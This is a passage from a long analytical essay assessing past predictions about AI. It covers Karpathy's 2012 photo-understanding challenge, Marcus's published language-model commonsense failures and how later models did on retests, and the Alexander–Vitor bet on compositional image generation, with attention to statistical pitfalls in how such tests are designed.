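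The evidence from 2023 is better, but it involves different pictures. *GPT-4 with Vision*, a guide by the software company Roboflow to OpenAI's first widely used model for images, describes a test with a meme about computer vision. The model explained why the meme was funny and how its parts were connected, but it misread the label "GPU" as "NVIDIA BURGER". Researchers at Microsoft tried the same model on many kinds of tasks. According to *GPT-4 Opens Its Eyes*, they reported only qualitative results, which show what the model could do but not how often it succeeded. If it could explain that meme, it could probably explain Souza's photograph too, which would put the first real success about eleven years after Karpathy's post.

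### Why a famous picture is a poor test

By then, however, a correct explanation of this photograph was weak evidence. The caption already says that Obama "jokingly" put his toe on the scale while Nicholson weighed himself. Karpathy's post, online since 2012, explains the rest of the joke step by step. A model trained on the web may have seen the picture, the caption and the explanation. Even without having memorised the picture, it could perhaps recall the right text just by recognising Obama and a scale.

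Nobody has shown that Flamingo or GPT-4 arrived at an answer this way, but the usual precaution wouldn't have prevented it. The Flamingo team removed copies of benchmark images from part of its training data, and a picture from a blog post isn't a benchmark image. The example also became better known with every attempt. Azerbayev (2023) presented it to students as "Andrej Karpathy's CV Challenge" (CV meaning computer vision) in *Flamingo*, a lecture at Yale.

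Two anecdotes about Flamingo involve private photographs, which avoid this problem. Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind showed the model a picture of his father's used potato press. It first guessed an ice crusher, reached the right answer after two hints, and then explained how the press works. In an interview with CVPR Daily, a former DeepMind researcher recalled uploading a picture of a family cat and said Flamingo answered all their questions about it. The researcher had been "pretty much a sceptic" about making models larger, and this was their first "wow" moment. Both stories are better evidence than the Obama dialogue of how Flamingo handles pictures it hasn't seen, but neither picture required it to work out what somebody else believes.

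A proper test would need many such pictures. The neuroscientist Gabriel Kreiman proposes a Turing test for vision, which a program passes if nobody can distinguish its answers from a person's for any question about any image. An easier test could use paired photographs, modelled on Levesque's twin sentences. A photographer could restage the prank with unknown people and take each picture twice, once with the foot on the scale and once with it on the floor just behind. A program that explains the joke in both cases has recognised a familiar kind of scene without checking the detail that makes it funny.

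### What vision-language models still miss

The weekly caption contest in *The New Yorker* regularly produces new visual jokes. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) turned it into a benchmark with three tasks: match a caption to its cartoon, pick out a winning caption, and explain why it is funny. On the first task, with five options and only the picture to go on, the best model chose correctly 62 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for people and 20 per cent for random guessing.

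For the explanations, the researchers gave language models written descriptions of the cartoons so that the models didn't have to interpret the images. GPT-4 did best, but readers still preferred the human explanation in more than two-thirds of comparisons, so interpreting images was not the only obstacle. These results are several model generations old, and current models may do much better. Still, researchers evidently didn't consider the problem solved in April 2026, when *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) proposed a special way to train models on humour.

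Other studies look at perception itself. *Grounded Intuition of GPT-Vision's Abilities with Scientific Images* (2023) examined how OpenAI's model describes scientific figures. Its descriptions depended heavily on the wording of the request and were particularly sensitive to false text in an image and to the relative positions of things.

*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Garjani and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of weakness on standard vision tasks. The researchers tested seven general models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, against specialist programs. Most general models can only answer in text, so the researchers broke each task into simple questions. To locate a sheep, for example, they divided the picture into a grid, asked which cells contained any part of the sheep, discarded the rest and repeated this with a finer grid. To test depth perception,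 they marked two patches and asked which was nearer.

Such a procedure loses precision no matter who or what answers the questions, so the researchers also ran the specialist programs through it and measured what a blind guess would score.

| Task | GPT-4o | Specialist, same procedure | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects (average precision, lenient overlap rule) | 60.6 | 90.1 | under 0.01 |
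| Labelling every pixel (% correct) | 68.6 | 81.7 | 0.3 |
| Which of two patches is nearer (% correct) | 70.6 | 93.7 | 54.2 |
| Left-right tilt of surfaces (correlation with the truth) | −0.14 | 0.64 | −0.48 |

GPT-4o closes 84 per cent of the gap between a blind guess and the specialist's score when it labels pixels, 67 per cent when it finds objects, and only 41 per cent when it judges which patch is nearer. Ramachandran and colleagues conclude that the general models perform respectably across the tasks, but that none comes close to the best specialists at any of them. They also find that all the general models are notably better at identifying things than at judging their shape and position in space.

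That weakness matters for Karpathy's example because whether Obama's foot is on the scale or behind it is a question about depth. GPT-4o got nearly three in ten depth comparisons wrong. Those comparisons used random patches of indoor scenes, so the error rate doesn't apply directly to feet and scales. Still, given that rate, a model could quite possibly explain the prank fluently and fail the twin photographs.

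The gap was already shrinking within the study. The o4-mini model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, got 74.1 per cent of the depth comparisons right, and in a smaller trial OpenAI's o1 and o3 matched GPT-4o at recognising things and beat it on geometry. These models all date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

### Distance, data and embodiment

Karpathy's phrase "very, very far" is too vague to score. About nine and a half years passed before he judged a system to be on track, and whether that counts as very far depends on what a reader in 2012 would have understood by the phrase. Someone who took him to mean several decades was misled. But ten years is a long time in computing, and systems beat ImageNet, the test the field was using, in three. His post is best read as an accurate account of the field in 2012, written in a gloomy mood.

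Karpathy was mostly wrong about data. DeepMind built Flamingo in roughly the way he doubted would work, by applying a learning algorithm to images, video and text. The training set included 43 million web pages, more than two billion pictures with descriptions and 27 million short videos. Nobody had to collect data specifically about how scales work. Like Bar-Hillel with his encyclopedia, Karpathy had assumed that people would need to supply such knowledge deliberately, but ordinary text turned out to contain a great deal of it. In a small version of Flamingo, replacing the language model with one trained on a smaller, less carefully filtered collection of text lowered the overall score from 70.7 to 62.8.

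His remark about the right data "in the right form" has held up better. The Flamingo team trained one small vision network on 312 million pictures with fairly long descriptions and another on 1.8 billion pictures with shorter, noisier ones. The first labelled 40.8 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly and the second 35.2 per cent, despite having nearly six times as many examples. In another experiment, adding web pages and videos to a collection of captioned pictures raised the overall score from 54.7 to 64.9, although some of that gain may come from having more data. The result came from new designs as well as more data.

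The guess about embodiment has fared worst. According to OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*, the company trained GPT-4 with vision much as it would a text-only language model, but on images as well as text. The model had no body and no years of continuous experience, yet it could explain a visual joke. Karpathy could reply that it doesn't interpret scenes "like we do", and the poor results on depth are to be expected from a system that has never reached for anything. But the specialist programs in the same study have no bodies either, and the two that made the depth comparisons got 88 and 94 per cent of them right.

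## Lists of language-model mistakes, retested on later models

The psychologist Gary Marcus has published lists of simple questions that language models got wrong, and other people have tried many of those questions on later models. His first list appeared in January 2020 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an essay in The Gradient about a model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. That August, Marcus and Ernest Davis, one of the designers of the Winograd challenge, published a second list in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review.

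Most items are unfinished texts for the model to continue. The table shows two from each list. The answers in the last column come from Scott Alexander's *My Bet* (2022), a blog post in which he retested 15 of the items on a newer version of GPT-3.

| Start of the text | Published mistake | Newer GPT-3, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another. The total number is | "five trophies" (GPT-2) | "three" |
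| Someone goes home and leaves their keys in a pub. By now the keys are | "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere" (GPT-2) | "in my purse" |
| Someone with a bad cold has poured a little grape juice into their cranberry juice. "You are very thirsty. So you" | "drink it. You are now dead." (GPT-3) | "decide to take a sip" |
| A defence lawyer's suit trousers are stained, but the bathing suit is clean. "You decide that you should wear" | "the bathing suit to court" (GPT-3) | The bathing suit, with a warning that it is not normal court attire |

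Marcus credited GPT-2 with good grammar, staying on topic and coping with typing errors. But it got only about 20.6 per cent right on a small benchmark he had presented in December 2019, and its answers changed between attempts. Given a text about a man from Delphi in Greece, it gave his most likely language as Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic in different attempts.

### From mistakes to a method claim

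Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of the old dispute between nativism and empiricism. Nativists, such as the linguist Noam Chomsky, believe that a mind starts with built-in structure for things like grammar, objects and time, while empiricists, such as John Locke, believe that nearly everything comes from experience. GPT-2 had very little built in and learned from an enormous amount of text, so Marcus reasoned that if the empiricists were right, it should have acquired dependable knowledge. He concluded that the experiment had failed "so far" and that it was time to consider "investing in different approaches". A month later, *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) proposed a hybrid approach that would combine learning with explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of how the world works.

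Marcus was also answering Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had said that perfectly predicting the next word would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus objected that people constantly understand sentences they did not predict.

Marcus and Davis made the method claim most plainly in their article on GPT-3, where they wrote that more data gives a more fluent approximation to language but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence". They thought a hundred times more data had helped only a bit. By the figures in the two articles, though, the text had grown about elevenfold, from 40 to 450 gigabytes, while the number of parameters had grown more than a hundredfold, from 1.5 billion to 175 billion.

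The word "trustworthy" matters because Marcus and Davis knew that GPT-3 could correctly answer an item it had failed if the wording changed. When GPT-3 received the grape-juice story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous and safe mixtures, it correctly chose "safe". They complained that a user can't know in advance which wording will work.

### What the retests found

| Source | Model | Items | Right |
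|---|---|---|---|
| *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* | GPT-3 | Marcus's GPT-2 questions, reworded | All |
| Alexander | GPT-3 of 2022 | 9 from the GPT-2 list | 5 to 7 |
| Alexander | GPT-3 of 2022 | 6 from the GPT-3 list | 4.5 |
| Davis and Marcus | GPT-3 of 2022 | 80 from their full GPT-3 tests | 40 |
| *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* | GPT-4 | Alexander's 15 | 15 |

The first of these, a forum post, introduced its questions with a text in which the physicist Stephen Hawking answers questions "clearly and correctly". Given that introduction, GPT-3 answered them all well, including one about cookies on plates that GPT-2 had got wrong.

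Alexander kept the published wording. He counted five of the nine GPT-2 items as clearly right and two as debatable. In one of the debatable answers, a person from Trenton, New Jersey, speaks fluent Spanish. Marcus wanted English, but Alexander thought hardly any American would bother to tell another that they spoke it. On the GPT-3 list, he counted four clear successes, half a point for the lawyer item, and one outright failure, on a story that Marcus and Davis had taken from a 1972 doctoral thesis. In the story, a friend advises against buying Jack a top because he already has one. The model continued with "He will like a bottom," when the natural continuation is that Jack will make the buyer take it back.

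*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that in 2023 GPT-4 correctly continued that story and the other 14 texts. The only addition to the wording was an opening instruction to complete each text in 50 words or fewer.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran nearly all their tests, not just the published failures, and got a much less impressive result. In 2020 GPT-3 had succeeded in 45 per cent of 157 tests, which used about 80 different texts, most of them at two settings. In 2022 it succeeded in 50 per cent of 80 tests. The newer model gave fewer bizarre answers but got some things wrong that the old one had got right. For example, when six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

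With so few tests, a rise of five percentage points could easily be chance. It is also compatible with a true rise of nearly 20 points, so the rerun is weak evidence that nothing improved. Davis and Marcus also marked strictly. They failed an otherwise acceptable answer about a diner with soup and no spoon because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork. They also failed the lawyer's answer, though it was almost the same as the one Alexander had given half a point.

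### Alexander's argument from size

Alexander used these results to defend a bet about computer-generated pictures. Like Piper later, he described a cycle in which a critic, usually Marcus, says that some trivial task requires true intelligence, a bigger model does it, and the critic moves on to slightly harder tasks. Alexander expected the next mistakes to disappear in the same way within a year or two. But he said this didn't prove Marcus wrong, since someone could stop ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that matched keywords, from saying hello in the middle of a conversation without bringing it any closer to intelligence.

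In a later reply to Marcus, Alexander compared the models with the brain. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about a hundred billion, while the brain might have the equivalent of 100 trillion, a figure he called irresponsible. If GPT-3 reasons better than GPT-2 but is still a thousand times smaller than the brain, its failures can't show that a brain-sized model would fail too. This is a fair objection to Marcus's inference from GPT-2. But the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 doesn't show where improvement will stop, and Alexander said he was close to 50–50 on whether scaling would be enough.

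He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 11 out of 15 to GPT-3's 9.5. Marcus had argued that GPT-3's silly answers showed it lacked a model of the world. Alexander replied that five-year-olds reason worse than adults without lacking any part of the brain, so a silly answer need not mean a whole faculty is missing. However, the comparison is anecdotal because it involved only one child and 15 questions, and similar scores can result from very different mistakes.

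The retests also don't separate the effect of size from the effects of other changes. Marcus identified the GPT-3 of 2022 as InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, so this training may explain as much of the improvement as any increase in size. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell what explained GPT-4's improvement because, as Marcus complained, the company didn't disclose the model's size, architecture or training data. The retests support the more modest claim that later models usually avoid the particular mistakes critics published about earlier ones.

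Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended the pattern in a post of 2025. The week before, Marcus had found mistakes in the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. Asked for a table of American states with their population, area and income, it left several out. Todd gave the same request to o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, and got all 50. The model also added a column for population density and counted the vowels in each state's name, apparently without error. (Marcus had asked for the vowels in Canadian provinces.)

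Todd's history of the earlier rounds is less careful. He wrote that Marcus had listed 15 problems for GPT-3, but nine of them were GPT-2's mistakes.

Pinker doubted in 2022 that each larger model would avoid its predecessor's blunders. He added that even if it did, this would not show that human language works the way these models do, or that general intelligence was near.

### Marcus's replies

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but denied that anyone had solved the general problems behind the examples. He and Davis had sorted these problems into categories such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects. Marcus offered to bet that if GPT-4 was basically the same design with more data, he and Davis would find lots of failures within a day of unrestricted access. Alexander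 declined because he expected them to find the failures.

Such a bet would be a poor test of GPT-4, because even a very good model could lose. If a model fails 1% of questions, a tester who asks 500 in a day will find about five failures on average, and the chance of finding none is less than 1%. A person who answered 500 questions in a day would also make some mistakes. A persistent type of mistake is interesting only if it stays common. A commenter on the GPT-4 retest similarly argued that if some classes of problem really do stay hard, somebody should be able to build a benchmark on which models keep struggling.

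The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Todd's retest shows that o1 avoided GPT-4o's mistakes in compiling tables and counting letters, but not how often o1 would lose track of where a set of keys is. A 2026 vision study by Ramachandran and colleagues is better evidence about physical understanding. In that study o4-mini, a later reasoning model, still got about a quarter of its depth comparisons wrong. This supports Marcus's view as it applies to pictures, but it doesn't show that the same model would misunderstand a short story about furniture.

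Marcus also passed on a suggestion that OpenAI might have added his examples to its training data. This is hard to rule out because the company keeps that data secret. Training on ordinary web pages could have the same effect, since the articles explain what is wrong with each answer. However, the rerun by Davis and Marcus suggests the effect was small in 2022. Their tests had been online for almost two years, with marks and comments, and the newer GPT-3 still got only half of them right. Alexander tried a similar example alongside each published one and saw no sign of special preparation.

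Contamination probably doesn't explain o1's success, because the model was already on sale when Marcus published his list of mistakes, about a week before Todd tried the same requests. The evidence against contamination is thinner for GPT-4, where one commenter reworded a couple of the items and got equally good answers. It is too late to run a test like Todd's on the 2020 items. Correct answers to them are now on the web, so a perfect score by a 2026 model on the published wording would prove almost nothing.

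His complaint about reliability has held up better. He wrote that the core problem had always been that these systems "aren't stable or trustworthy", and predicted that GPT-4 would have the same problem, even if breaking it took three paragraphs instead of one. GPT-4's 15 correct answers don't refute this. Even if the questions were a random sample of their kind, a model that fails 18 per cent of the time would still get all 15 right about one time in 20. Showing with the same confidence that a model fails less than 1 per cent of the time would take about 300 correct answers in a row.

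Todd's retest doesn't refute it either. He assumed that his table still contained some errors, "just as I'd expect from most human assistants", and he agreed with Marcus that agents, programs that carry out longer tasks on their own, were not yet working well. Human assistants are the right comparison, but neither man measured how often they get such a table wrong. Until someone does, "trustworthy" has no agreed threshold, and nobody can mark the sentence about trustworthy intelligence true or false.

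### Are the later systems hybrids?

Marcus's 2022 claim was about language models "on their own", not those combined with symbolic systems, which are programs that apply explicit rules. He gave Jurassic-X, from the company AI21, as an example of such a combination. He stated this exception, and the condition about GPT-4's design, before GPT-4 or o1 came out, so he can't fairly be accused of inventing them later as excuses. His position is like that of Ben, the invented critic whose claim covered only larger models and more text.

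Todd describes reasoning models such as o1 as language models "with a bunch of extra reinforcement learning", which is training by trial and error. Because that is more than additional text, o1's performance doesn't refute Marcus's claim that more text is not enough. But reasoning training isn't what Marcus recommended in 2020 either, since nobody writes down facts about keys and pubs or builds a model of physical objects into the program. The training therefore counts against his claim that progress requires built-in knowledge and explicit models of the world.

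Tools give Marcus a better case, because a language model that calls a calculator, runs code or searches a database is using exactly the kind of rule-following program he wanted to include. He could reasonably count the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a hybrid, since it combined Claude with Lean. His opponents could reply that the neural network found the argument and Lean only confirmed it.

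In 2022 Alexander gave probabilities for this part of the disagreement. He gave a 90 per cent chance that the first system most people accept as artificial general intelligence will descend in some important way from the methods behind GPT-3. He gave a 66 per cent chance that it will do so without the deliberate symbolic additions that Marcus favours, and a 40 per cent chance that it will need no further major change of method. Readers can tell from these forecasts, but not from the argument about bathing suits, which kinds of addition would count against him.

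### Why items that a model failed are poor test items

Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. A critic asks them once and publishes the 50 or so that it gets wrong. If a second person puts those 50 to the same model, it will get about 25 right, so its score on the published list will rise from zero to about 50 per cent with no change in the model.

In practice some questions are harder than others. If the chance of a right answer has mean *m* and variance *v* across the questions, a model retested on the questions it failed has an expected score of *m* − *v*/(1 − *m*). When *m* is one half and every question is equally hard, *v* is zero and the model scores 50 per cent, as in the example. If it always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, *v* is 0.25 and it scores zero on the retest. Language models usually choose their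 words partly at random, so they fall in between, and part of any successor's improvement on a list of failures is an artefact of how the list was selected.

Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, explain that they first tried their texts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and kept only those it failed to continue sensibly. When a colleague ran these texts on GPT-3 itself, the model succeeded on 45 per cent of them. Chance may not explain all of these successes, because the two versions may have differed, but the improvement did not come from a new generation of model.

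Their full results also weaken two of Alexander's four clear successes. In one published failure, a table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's continuation has the door sawn in half. In another, a guest stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and the continuation changes subject to the Cremation Association of North America. But GPT-3 had also been run at a second setting in 2020, and there it continued both texts sensibly. The hosts took the table apart, and the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. The newer model handled both texts well in 2022, but GPT-3 could already do so on some runs.

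An article in Communications of the ACM pointed out that six examples are also too few to measure improvement, and that retesting only failures can reveal progress but not deterioration. The selection also favours the critics, because readers of the magazine article saw six failures and had to follow a link to find 71 successes. Marcus and Davis did publish the successes, called their totals "essentially meaningless" and discouraged researchers from using the collection to measure progress. Davis described the results on a later page, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and left out about ten correct answers to one story. The weakness of the 2020 tests was partly outside the critics' control, because OpenAI had refused them access and they could ask a colleague who had it to run only so many tests.

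Neither side had a proper human baseline. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of language models, gave some of the texts to its workers. Six of 15 wrote that the lawyer wore the bathing suit to court, and one gave the reason that the client was guilty anyway. A third of those asked to finish a sentence about growing up in Mykonos, Hamburg or Trenton named an unexpected language, such as Dothraki from *Game of Thrones*. The workers presumably knew how lawyers dress, but a joke is a legitimate way to complete a story, so an odd continuation is poor evidence that a person or a model lacks knowledge.

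Explicit questions avoid this problem only if their wording is fixed beforehand. Alexander rephrased the item about the keys twice after the model had failed it, and got the right answer on the second attempt. This showed that the model could produce the answer, but it also gave the model extra chances that it didn't get on the items it had already passed.

### A fairer test

A fair test would start with a class of question, such as where an object is after its owner has put it down and gone somewhere else. Writers who haven't seen any model's answers would produce, say, 200 new stories in pairs, like Levesque's twin sentences, so that the owner leaves the keys behind in one story and takes them along in the other. Each story would end with a plain question. The old and new models would both answer all 200, so the test could detect decline as well as progress. Adults and children would answer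 the same questions. The markers would follow a rule written in advance and wouldn't know whose answers they were reading.

Each model should answer every story several times, because an average error rate doesn't show whether a model keeps failing the same stories. A model that fails every story one time in 20 has an error rate of 5 per cent, and so does one that always fails the same ten of the 200 stories and only those. Asking three times and taking the majority answer cuts the first model's error rate to about 0.7 per cent if its errors are independent, but doesn't help with the second. To test Marcus's complaint that users can't predict which wording will work, the retest should also measure the error rate across several wordings of the same story.

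A test like this could also settle a forecast Alexander made in 2022. He gave a 66 per cent chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning. He suggested that one possible standard would be beating a ten-year-old on questions like Marcus's.

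## A three-year bet on generating images from descriptions

The bet Alexander was defending in 2022 was about DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that draws pictures from written descriptions. He had tried to design stained-glass windows with it. When he asked for a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, the results ranged from a library with a stained-glass window to a creature half human and half raven. He expected such problems to "go away with a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor thought this was naive, and they bet $100 on it.

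### Who wears the lipstick

DALL-E 2 could usually draw each thing in a description, but it often put them together wrongly. It lacked compositionality, the ability to work out what a whole description means from its words and the way they are combined. In "an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick", for example, the astronaut should hold the fox and the fox should wear the lipstick, but DALL-E 2 often put the lipstick on the astronaut. A program that treats the description as an unordered list of words would make the same mistake, because the list doesn't link the lipstick to the fox and pictures usually show lipstick on people.

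Marcus's example, a horse riding an astronaut, posed the same difficulty as Bar-Hillel's pen and inkstand. Marcus's point, as he explains in *Image generation*, was that understanding unusual phrases takes more than statistical matching.

Vitor argued that DALL-E 2 failed because it had no internal model of the world. He thought language models had the same weakness and so did well only with vague requests, such as for a poem. "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me," he wrote. An AI-complete problem is one as hard as building a general intelligence.

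Marcus had made a different claim in a tweet that April, which Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus* reproduces. He wrote that artificial general intelligence would require compositionality. Vitor thought that compositionality would require general intelligence, so a program that composed scenes perfectly but could do little else would refute his claim but not Marcus's.

Newer language models had stopped making mistakes that older ones made, and Alexander extrapolated from this to image models. In *My Bet* he guessed that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was much bigger than DALL-E 2 but basically no different, and that it could solve all of these image-generation problems.

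### The terms

They negotiated in the comments on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander first offered to bet that an AI would draw the stained-glass raven scene before 2025. Vitor wanted a pass mark of three out of five, with similarly complex prompts in different styles. Alexander then proposed these scenes:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library, a raven on her shoulder, a key in the raven's mouth.
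2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat.
3. Digital art: a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail.
4. 3D render: the astronaut, the fox and the lipstick.
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

On 1 June 2025 they would give the prompts to the best image generator of the day, as chosen by Alexander, and have it draw ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct "in every particular". Under the original terms the loser would pay $100, though Surge AI, which later judged some of the pictures, gives the stake as $3,000. If they disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would decide, with another reader, Cassander, as backup. If they couldn't get access to the best model, they would look at its maker's public demonstrations, and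 if those didn't settle the bet, nobody would pay.

The terms had gaps. A reader of the thread asked whether a picture would pass if the man wore the top hat, which the grammar of the second prompt allows. The terms also did not cover generators that refused to draw people.

### Three months, then three years

In September 2022, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, on Astral Codex Ten, that Google's Imagen had passed. Google did not let Imagen draw people, so he had replaced every person in the prompts with a robot. He judged that Imagen got the cat, llama and basketball prompts right. Another Google program, Parti, got two prompts right, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion got none. Since Google had announced Imagen in May, he thought the ability had probably existed before he made the bet.

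Readers objected that the robots might have made the task easier. Men in pictures often wear top hats and robots rarely do, so a program could put the hat on the cat without following the sentence. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten tested this objection on other programs, with mixed results. DALL-E put the hat on the robot in all eight pictures of the robot version. Craiyon, a smaller program, got two pictures out of nine right with a robot and none out of nine with a man. Alexander thought the substitution had made the farmer harder to draw. He later wrote that he and Vitor had agreed to the substitution, though his 2022 announcement described it as a workaround.

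The stronger objection was that the pictures did not match the prompts. Surge AI showed them to ten raters. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. Five accepted the best picture of the llama, but others thought its bell looked like a globe. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Imagen therefore passed on one prompt if a majority had to accept the picture, two if a tie was enough, and none if all ten had to agree, so it fell short of three under every version of the rule.

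Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait for the deadline. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes what happened next.

| Pictures from | Generator | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen, with robots | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen, with robots | Surge AI's raters | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
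| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

OpenAI released DALL-E 3 within two years, as Alexander had guessed, but it still left out the bell on the llama's tail and the raven's key. Prediction market users had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62 per cent. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.38, worse than the 0.25 they would have got for saying 50 per cent.

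Imagen 3 probably reached the pass mark about six months before the deadline. Alexander judged that it passed on three prompts, and *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong post, counted four passes from only four pictures per prompt. Both judged that it failed on the stained-glass raven. On this evidence, Alexander would probably have lost the simpler bet he first offered, which was about that picture alone and expired at the end of 2024.

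On 1 June 2025 GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. (Alexander says OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2025, but it came out a year earlier.) Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won" and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. The question of colour affected only that picture, and the other four were correct regardless. Alexander announced the result on 8 July.

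### What ten attempts allow

If a generator gets a scene right with probability *q* in each picture, and the pictures are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* pictures is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* = 0.2 and *n* = 10, that is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent, so a generator that gets four out of five pictures wrong will usually pass a prompt.

The bet required this on three prompts out of five. The table assumes that all five prompts are equally hard.

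| Chance that one picture is right | Passes a prompt with ten pictures | Wins the bet with ten pictures per prompt | Wins the bet with one picture per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 50% |

Alexander would have had an even chance of winning with a generator that got only about 7 per cent of its pictures right. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten made a similar point, noting that three good pictures out of 50, or 6 per cent, were enough to win.

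Vitor had noticed this too. After the first claim of victory, he wrote that the terms were too generous to Alexander, because taking only the best picture made the task too easy. He had realised this shortly after agreeing to the terms but wouldn't back out.

Real prompts vary in difficulty, and this can matter more than the average success rate. A generator that always drew the farmer correctly and always failed the other four prompts would also be right 20 per cent of the time, but it would never win. The result can also depend heavily on the number of pictures allowed. In 2022, Parti got two prompts right within ten pictures and a third on the eleventh, so by Alexander's own marking one more attempt would have turned its loss into a win.

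Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge who accepts one wrong picture in 20 has a 40 per cent chance of accepting at least one out of ten wrong pictures. Alexander, who accepted a robot as a farmer because it had a little hat, had money on the result and was looking through ten pictures per prompt for one he could accept.

Allowing ten attempts was defensible in 2022. DALL-E 2 drew ten pictures at a time, and someone who needs one illustration can throw the other nine away. But a generator that draws a scene correctly only once in ten attempts would pass this test, even though a user couldn't rely on it.

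GPT-4o's result is much stronger than the bet required. A generator that was right 20 per cent of the time would get all five prompts right on the first attempt only about once in 3,000 runs. Five successes out of five suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate above 55 per cent on prompts like these. That rate may not hold for new prompts, because these had been public for three years.

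### Harder scenes

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but objected to the suggestion that AI had therefore mastered compositionality, the word Alexander had used in describing the bet. He argued that developers can train a model on any known set of prompts without giving it a general ability. Within minutes he found new prompts that GPT-4o failed. One was for five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed it four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

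Training on the five famous prompts probably doesn't explain the result. Marcus himself reported that GPT-4o also correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. In the comments on the 2025 announcement, someone who appears to be Alexander replied that models did about as well on other prompts of the same difficulty. A reader also got a good picture of a horse riding a cowboy.

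Marcus's prompt is harder because it asks for five figures, each with an unusual feature, in a fixed order from left to right. His test was also stricter than the bet. A generator with a 20 per cent chance of drawing the scene would fail all four attempts 41 per cent of the time, but would usually succeed at least once in ten. His four failures are good evidence that GPT-4o can't draw such a scene reliably, but weak evidence that it can't draw one at all.

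Alexander found a similar limit. He asked GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven on its shoulder carrying a key. The picture was not quite right. He compared the model to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once. He expected the problem to go away when models could draw part of a picture, check it against the request and continue.

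Some failures may come from drawing rather than from understanding the request. Image generators tend to set clocks to ten past ten, the time on most clocks in photographs. When a reader asked ChatGPT to write code that would draw a watch showing 3:20, instead of generating a picture, the hands were still wrong, but not set to ten past ten. Anthropic's Claude got the same request almost exactly right. This suggests that a language model can work out where the hands belong even when an image generator misplaces them. Trouble with drawing doesn't explain the bear's missing head so easily, since GPT-4o also misread its own pictures when Marcus asked it to check them.

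Other evidence from 2025 points the same way. Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, gave GPT-4o three chances at each of 17 old prompts, where the bet allowed ten. If the attempts were independent, a generator with a 20 per cent success rate would succeed at least once in three attempts about half the time. Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* describes the labels that GPT-5 adds to its own pictures as "reliably and absurdly bad". *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) treated the ability of such systems to accurately draw several objects in several relations as an open question, although it tested an older generator, DALL-E 3. Marcus, in *What scaling does and doesn’t buy you*, praised the graphics of Google's Nano Banana but maintained that parts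 and wholes still caused trouble. This evidence is about a year old, and image generators may have improved since.

### Which claims the result tests

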